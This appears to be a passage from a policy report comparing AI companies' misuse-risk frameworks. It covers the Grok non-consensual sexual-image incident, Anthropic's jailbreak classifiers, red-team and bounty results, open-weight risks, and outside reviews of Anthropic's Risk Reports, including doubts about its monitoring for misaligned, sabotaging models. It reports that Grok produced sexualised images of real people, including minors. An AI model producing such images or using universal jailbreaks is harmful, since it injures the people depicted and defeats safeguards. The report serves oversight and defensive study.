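AI companies can learn the most from other industries in governance, where banks and airlines have decades of experience. Even so, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. In risk analysis and evaluation, no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments vaguer. For example, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

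The most important result for coverage is that nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red-teaming might turn up new risks, but neither described a process for finding them. A few companies did better at watching for new risks after release, including Meta and Cohere, which each scored 50%. Meta also scored 75% for having a way to add new areas of risk to its assessments.

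Companies' coverage of known risks was also narrow. Stelling and colleagues looked for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four, yet it scored 43% on this criterion while OpenAI scored 63%, partly because OpenAI detailed the ways a model might act on its own. A higher score therefore doesn't mean a company has considered more kinds of misuse. The four areas also did not include fraud or sexual images.

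The study can't show that integration prevents misuse. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, without checking whether companies kept them or whether the promised processes were any good. They ignored all other documents, so a company that handled fraud under its usage policy got no credit for it. They also graded every framework against an integrated ideal, which three of them had helped devise. A framework written only for misuse would lose marks for not covering loss of control, however well it dealt with scams. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's marks are for a May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

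### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI deliberately narrowed its list of risks in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (roughly, not already posed by existing tools), and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. It moved several other dangers, including nuclear and radiological weapons, to a list for further research, and left persuasion off both lists.

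Persuasion was one of the main categories in OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework. The category's highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI later removed both this category and one for "unknown unknowns".

OpenAI still manages the risk of persuasion, but now does so through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. The main loss was in testing, because the company would stop assessing models for this risk before releasing them, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

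OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It did not say which one. Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that persuasion might fail, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A false story usually takes time to spread, and other people can rebut it. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can leave out harms it has time to correct, but doubts that persuasion is always one of them. People whom a model has persuaded may not see anything to correct.

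Another critic, Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of CDT worried that companies would give a risk lower priority just as their models came close to posing it. But an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought usage rules were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion, because it is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon.

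Persuasion is a less clear-cut risk, because a persuasive model may do good as well as harm. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found, for example, that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The possibility of good uses is a reason to rely heavily on monitoring how people use a model, but a weaker reason to give up testing, since a company could learn from even a rough test that its new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

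OpenAI's May 2026 framework for legal compliance covers manipulation again. This is some evidence that outside requirements with a broad scope can lead a company to cover a kind of misuse that it had dropped under its own criteria.

### Grok and sexual images of real people

Frameworks limited to catastrophes may overlook sexual images made without consent, because no single image could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. NIST's misuse guidelines list these images as a harm to manage.

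In late 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million such images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives the period as 29 December to 9 January and puts the number that probably showed minors at 23,000. This would be about 250,000 images a day, with about 1,900 of them probably showing minors.

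xAI had last updated its framework on 30 December, the second day of that period. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) covers "malicious use and loss of control", which sounds broad, but it concentrates on weapons, mass violence and attacks on critical infrastructure. It pays particular attention to catastrophic risk as Californian law defines it, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The previous version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), had the same scope and a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

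The December framework doesn't mention sexual images. Its closest safeguard is a general policy of training models to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm to others, which might cover some requests for sexual images of children. All of its named tests for malicious use concern biology, chemistry or hacking. xAI's two numerical conditions for release were that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. A model could have met both conditions and still generated images that undressed anyone on request.

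xAI also wrote that it watched the public's use of Grok on X and responded rapidly to "risks such as the kind contemplated herein". Stelling and colleagues had given the company only 10% for this practice when they graded the August version, because it appeared to be limited to risks the company had already identified. The Grok images show the problem with that limit. They appeared in public, on the very platform xAI said it was watching, but they were not a kind of risk that the framework discussed.

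Yet xAI had not overlooked the harm altogether. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 2 January 2025, prohibited users from depicting people "in a pornographic manner" or sexualising children. Grok still made sexual images of minors when users asked for them, and Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that these images appeared to violate the company's own policy.

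X's legally required risk assessments did no better. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for and reduce serious risks across their services, so it resembles an integrated framework. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One report discussed child sexual abuse material but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". The child protection measures in X's reports were mostly age checks on users, which do not protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

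Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it that X should have included it. The European Commission took up that question on 26 January 2026, when it announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features and whether it had sent the Commission a special report before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December.

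xAI acted within days of the outcry over the images. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, although the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). It then blocked Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, Bloomberg reported in *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

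These measures had some effect. *Grok Unleashed* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that around half of a sample of Grok's images from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. But AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and xAI's separate image tool, Grok Imagine, had produced far more explicit material than Grok did on X. The quick fall suggests that xAI could have prevented many of the images from the start with safeguards that took about two weeks to build.

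The company, now called SpaceXSI, has since made its rule more specific. The *SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons". A clearer rule may help staff decide which accounts to suspend, but the old rule already prohibited much of what happened.

### The misuse that companies detect

Companies' reports on the misuse they have caught provide another check on coverage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists eight case studies. Four are about covert influence operations, three are about scams, including romance scams, and one is about what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. Half of the case studies therefore concern the kind of misuse most closely related to persuasion, a danger that OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier.

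This is better evidence for OpenAI's decision than it may seem. The company had said it would deal with persuasion partly by investigating misuse, and its investigators did find influence operations. But the cases can't show how many operations escaped notice, or whether a test before release would have made the models less useful to propagandists.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a wider range of misuse, found in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists the seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The hacking cases included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates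 who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. According to the radio station WDBO, the people misusing Claude ranged from spyware sellers to state-sponsored propagandists, and someone asked for help making a virus more harmful. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* links cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

The table matches the kinds of misuse in the two reports with the companies' main policies for severe risks. It leaves out distillation, which mostly involves copying a model, and virtual targeting, which appears in only one case.

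| Misuse detected | Company | Category in the company's main policy for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | OpenAI, Anthropic | None (OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025) |
| Scams and fraud | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| Surveillance | Anthropic | None |
| Conventional weapons | Anthropic | None |
| Hacking | Anthropic | None (Anthropic covers severe cases in its Frontier Compliance Framework) |
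| Biological misuse | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, if the possible harm is catastrophic |

Only biological misuse has its own category in the main policy. The companies' usage policies and investigators have to deal with nearly all other misuse, including much of the hacking. In a separate study of attackers' methods, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its Usage Policy's rules on hacking.

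Threat reports also miss some kinds of misuse, because investigators find what they look for and companies choose which cases to publish. Neither list includes sexual images of real people, although the Grok case shows how common they can be. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models at different stages. Even a company with a complete list of harms could miss a scam if its model only translated the messages.

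### Whether a longer list would have helped

Defenders of narrow frameworks can fairly say that these were not designed for everyday abuse. The Frontier Model Forum presents them as an addition to a company's other policies, and xAI had another policy that banned the images. On this view, xAI failed to enforce its rules, and adding a paragraph to a document about bioweapons would not have helped.

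X's reports to the EU support this reply. They were broad in scope and discussed child abuse material, but X rated the risk as low and left out the product that later generated such material. Resources matter too, because a very small team cannot do much with a longer list of misuses. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

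Still, it matters which document covers a harm. A company's framework for severe risks usually requires tests before release and specifies who decides whether the results are good enough. Usage policies mostly list what customers must not do, and the company finds out afterwards whether they obeyed. When OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to its usage policies, it stopped testing for it before release. None of xAI's numerical conditions for release concerned images, so staff had no reason under its framework to hold back an image editor that would undress children.

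Neither an integrated framework nor a separate misuse framework is enough by itself to prevent kinds of misuse from being overlooked. NIST's misuse guidelines cover both bioweapons and intimate images, while xAI's framework covered misuse and loss of control together but left out the images. In these cases, the gaps came mainly from limiting the framework to catastrophes. A company can keep that limit and still close the gap by requiring at least a basic test before release for every kind of misuse its usage policy bans. A tester could have found the problem with Grok in an afternoon, using a few photographs of consenting adults.

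The EU now requires something close to this for one kind of misuse. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that, since 2 December 2026, providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against generating non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. The rule is highly specific and applies before release, but it came almost a year after the Grok images. Specific rules usually have this weakness because somebody has to notice the harm first. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and would rather see regulators enforce the broad duties that X already had.

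## Which approach leads to stronger safeguards against misuse

Once a company has identified a kind of misuse, it still has to make that misuse difficult. One of the best-documented attempts is Anthropic's effort to keep its models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In May 2025, the company released a model under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which its policy required for any model that might have reached a threshold for help with such weapons. If a misuse-specific threshold leads to better safeguards than a general process does, the improvement should be visible in this case.

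### How a weapons threshold led to ASL-3

A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be well below this level. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to have stronger protections ready for its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

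Anthropic had started work well before then. In October 2024 it published a plan for ASL-3 that included most of the safeguard layers it later used. The researchers who built the main filter also described their work as part of the company's commitments under its policy. Anthropic committed to the safeguards before it had a model that might need them, which is fairly good evidence that the threshold caused at least some of the work. OpenAI's threshold for hacking similarly delayed GPT-6 Astra, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

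However, Anthropic's weapons threshold was part of a policy that also had thresholds for automated AI research. The case therefore supports having a specific threshold and safeguards for misuse, which a layered framework also provides. It offers little evidence about whether misuse needs its own framework.

### The layers of protection

Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers from a model, over weeks or months, to make a weapon. Having to find a new jailbreak for every question would slow that person down, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards for most of the dangerous questions in a field.

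The main layer consists of classifiers, AI models that check conversations as they happen and cut off dangerous answers. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower monitors then look for jailbreaks the classifiers missed. These monitors can be more accurate because they don't have to keep up with a live conversation, but they cannot stop an answer the user has already received.

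Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. It retrains the classifiers to block the jailbreaks it learns of. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biologists, can apply for an exemption from the classifiers. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, for example by limiting how much data can leave the company's systems.

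A narrow focus may make misuse filters stronger. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) suggests that few people have a reason to look for jailbreaks when the classifiers block only a few uses. If the same filter also blocked crude jokes and sexual fiction, many more people would try to break it, and some would publish their methods. This is one of the better arguments for keeping safeguards against extreme misuse separate from other safeguards, even when one team manages both.

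### Tests of the classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

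That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then opened a similar system to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. By comparison, Anthropic says that when it first wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks. This comparison is more informative than most because the company and the general topic are the same, although the science of safeguards also advanced in that time.

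*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest detailed figures. It compares four versions of the classifiers, counting an attack as a serious weakness if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Classifier system | Red-team attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
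|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computing required.

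The drop in computing overhead is clearer than the gain in strength. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, red-teamers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in other ways, including the models that the classifiers protected and the rules for rewarding red-teamers. But a safeguard that adds 1% to the computation required is much easier to extend to other kinds of misuse than one that adds nearly 25%.

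### Large differences between topics and companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several companies' safeguards and found universal jailbreaks in every system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new technique for the later one. Both jailbreaks got answers to requests about biological misuse at a high rate, so the improvement was in how much work the attacker had to do.

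Protection was much weaker for other topics than for biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes the gap partly to companies' use of extra monitors that look for only one kind of misuse. It also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

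This pattern fits the idea that thresholds help, since companies' thresholds have concentrated on weapons. But AISI points out that topics with few harmless uses are easier to defend. A company can block detailed questions about spreading a virus without losing many customers, but it would lose many by blocking questions about software flaws. Biology might therefore have had the strongest safeguards even without a threshold. AISI also did not measure whether the protection of other topics had declined, so its figures do not show that work on biology weakened it.

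Hacking provides a partial check because it has many legitimate uses and OpenAI has a threshold for it. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. That is much closer to the earlier figure for biology than to the 10 minutes for other content. This suggests that a company can make safeguards harder to bypass even on a topic with many legitimate uses, though the comparison is between different models and tests.

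Differences between companies are harder to explain by thresholds. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the same attacks against models from four companies in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It used an automated toolkit and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with that toolkit, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

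| Model | Company | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |

All four companies had published frameworks that covered biological weapons, and xAI's set a numerical condition for release. Yet the cost of breaking a model varied by a factor of at least 240. Claude Fable 5 also held up against the hacking attacks, although Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking.

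A written threshold is not enough to produce a strong safeguard. AISI attributes differences in safeguard strength mostly to how much effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying their defences. The models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, according to data from a public competition.

A threshold can still direct that effort, as it appears to have done at Anthropic. It probably works best when a company must have specific protections before release and test them against capable attackers. A general process could impose the same requirement, though not necessarily at the same level for every kind of misuse.

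### What a red team can and cannot establish

A red team that gets past a safeguard shows that a weakness exists and how much effort was enough to find it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the safeguard is secure, because other people may still find a way past it. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the table above, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

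Different testers can also get different results on the same model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI had found one for hacking in every round of testing before release. OpenAI's fixes between the tests may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI's main figures also assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold.

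Test results depend on the questions as well as the testers. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of biology questions, 72.3% of another, and every prompt from its own attack-planning study. The lower figures do not necessarily mean the safeguards are weak, since the public sets leave out some of the most dangerous questions. A filter that blocked every question in them might also refuse much of ordinary biology. A company that sets a target of "95% blocked" therefore has to specify which questions the target covers.

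Testers need to examine the whole system too. In the 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in how Anthropic had set up the classifier, not from a weakness in the classifier itself. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because parts that work well alone can fail in combination.

### Why test results go out of date

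A red-team result applies to one version of a system at one time. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it planned to release in 2025 might be less robust than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

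Attackers also learn, so a year-old test result may reveal little about current attackers. No participant in the first test of Anthropic's classifiers found a universal jailbreak. When red-teamers later attacked a system of the same general design, they found four, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. This was not an exact repeat of the first test, because the questions and the underlying model had changed.

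Regular reassessment helps with this problem under either kind of framework. An integrated process may make it easier to notice when a new product or model version has made an old result irrelevant, because it covers all of a company's releases. Misuse specialists still have to decide which attacks to retest.

### What bounties and monitoring add

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which extends testing after release. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak related to CBRN weapons. At the top rate, a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. But someone who could sell the jailbreak to criminals for more would have a financial incentive not to report it. This is partly why Anthropic watches black markets for signs that its rewards are too low.

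Bounties can also test the monitors. Anthropic runs its monitors on traffic from bounty participants, who are openly trying to defeat the safeguards, to see how many of the successful attacks the monitors catch. This is harder to measure in ordinary traffic, because the company doesn't know how many attacks the monitors missed.

The value of finding a jailbreak depends on how quickly the company can fix it. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and tested it on later ones, whose success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. However, wrongful refusals on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

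### From test results to residual risk

A safety case for misuse combines this evidence into a single argument that covers what an attacker would need, how the safeguards would prevent the attacker from getting it, and which assumptions the conclusion depends on. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and researchers have begun to write documents of this kind and to use test results to estimate residual risk.

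Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards has a similar form. It covers several ways an attacker could get sustained help, including public and private jailbreaks, a trusted customer's account, and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic considers public jailbreaks the most important route. It expects effective ones to be available at most one day in every five to ten, because they are hard to find and it can usually fix the weakness quickly.

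The company does not turn this into a numerical estimate of risk, which it thinks nobody can yet make with confidence. The illustrative calculation below uses the less favourable end of Anthropic's estimate, one day in five, and invented figures for everything else.

| | Attacker needs weeks of help | Attacker needs one day of help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without safeguards | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the needed help available through public jailbreaks | 20% | 100% |
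| Usefulness of a jailbroken model compared with an unguarded one | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the original risk that remains through public jailbreaks | 10% | 50% |
| Share that remains through all other routes | 3% | 3% |
| Residual yearly risk | 0.13% | 0.53% |

In the first column, the attacker can use the model on only a fifth of the days, and the calculation assumes that the risk falls in proportion. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, so the help the attacker still gets is half as useful. With the other routes added, the total is 13% of the original risk.

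In the second column, the attacker can wait for a day when a jailbreak is available. Even if one were available on only one day in ten, at random, the chance of at least one such day in a month would be about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The safeguards are the same in both columns, but they remove 87% of the risk in the first and only 47% in the second. A company with a tolerance of 0.2% could release the model only if it accepted the first column's estimate.

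Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs little help, but it considers such threats less likely. Further red-teaming of the classifiers could not settle whether they are, because that depends on how people make weapons. To find out, a company would need biologists and uplift studies with novices. It can use the general process to set the 0.2% tolerance and decide who may approve the release, but it would still need this specialised knowledge.

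### Budgets, access and open weights

A company's resources could matter more than its choice of framework. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards in its comparison to more than a year of steady investment, whereas xAI reportedly had a tiny safety team for most of 2025. A well-funded company with a general process could well build better filters than a small company with a detailed misuse framework.

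Comparisons between companies also have to account for who can use each model. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, the model was available to the public, while Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to a small group. A model with a few vetted users may rarely be misused even if its filters are weak.

Whether a model's weights are open makes a larger difference. Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitors. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI reported in December 2025 that the most capable open models were only four to eight months behind the closed ones, so an attacker blocked by ASL-3 safeguards might have been able to use a slightly older open model without them.

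AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still useful because they delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Even temporary safeguards can provide this benefit, but only if someone uses the delay to prepare.

Developers of open models can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might restore the removed knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum adds that users can supply missing knowledge in their prompts. Under either framework, the developer of an open model therefore has to judge before release what people could do with an unprotected copy.

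## Which approach makes companies easier to hold to account

Outsiders can hold a company to its safeguards only if they can tell whether it has kept its promises. A company can commit to a firm trigger, such as a capability threshold at which it must add filters before release. Alternatively, it can commit to making an overall judgement, weighing everything it knows and publishing its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

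Outsiders can check a promise based on a trigger more easily than one based on a judgement, because they only need to know whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguard was in place. Checking a judgement takes most of the company's evidence and the expertise to weigh it. Triggers suit misuse rules, while integrated frameworks tend to rely on judgements because they have to combine unlike risks. But a company can use either kind of promise in either kind of framework.

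### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards for a threshold in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

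Anthropic credits the old triggers with prompting it to develop its weapons classifiers, but found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

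Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but US politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it would need next may be impossible for any single company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

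GovAI also reports that any trigger can give a company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, if doing so means expensive safeguards or a pause. This problem is worst when the company itself decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | What Anthropic commits to on its own |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least the ASL-3 protections |
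| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by a model | Describe the models' abilities and how it monitors them |
| Automated research | Pursue the relevant goals in the Roadmap |

Only the weapons row, which concerns misuse, lists safeguards that an outsider could look for. Anthropic had already built them, so the promise required little new work. Nobody has comparable protection against a model that sabotages its developer's work, and Anthropic promises mainly to describe what it is doing about that risk.

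### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In Mowshowitz's view, the safety levels were meant to force Anthropic to do what it had agreed, even at great expense, or admit that it hadn't. The new policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become much more likely. Mowshowitz objects that a company judging its own argument can always convince itself if enough depends on the answer, and would trust several of Anthropic's competitors even less to judge theirs.

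Two GovAI writers also began with a negative view but became more positive. They note that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

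The escape clause would have let Anthropic carry on without the required safeguards by pointing to a reckless competitor, which considerably weakens the charge that it broke a promise. But Anthropic would have had to do so in public and, under the second version, make the case to the US government for regulation. Outsiders can no longer count on the embarrassment this would have caused the company. GovAI expects that if the company admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and went ahead anyway, this would attract much less attention than a pause.

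*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the argument continued in October between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin criticised both the new policy and the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which he considers weaker and says has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including its strict biological safeguards.

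Outsiders can easily check some of the Roadmap's goals. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 July 2026 to publish a roadmap for policymakers, and anyone can see whether it does. But it also wants a red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, and only Anthropic has the data to judge that.

### What outside reviewers found in the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. METR has reviewed parts of the February and August reports anyway.

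In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

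Writing for METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

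The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it did neither.

It also provides little evidence about misuse. The reviewers did not assess the August report's separate chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe by itself might still give a person with a laboratory the one piece of knowledge they lack. The doubts about monitoring are more relevant, because Anthropic plans to use AI to search its internal records for malicious employees as well as misaligned models. But those doubts do not concern the classifiers that screen customers' questions about weapons.

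Outsiders can check the classifiers that guard against misuse more directly than they can check for misalignment. FAR.AI could attack several companies' models and compare the results, whereas people outside a company cannot observe its unreleased models unless it gives them access. Published reports and privileged access therefore matter more for holding a company to account over misalignment than over misuse.

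METR's third review, in November, again concerned automated research, and this time METR had much better access. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

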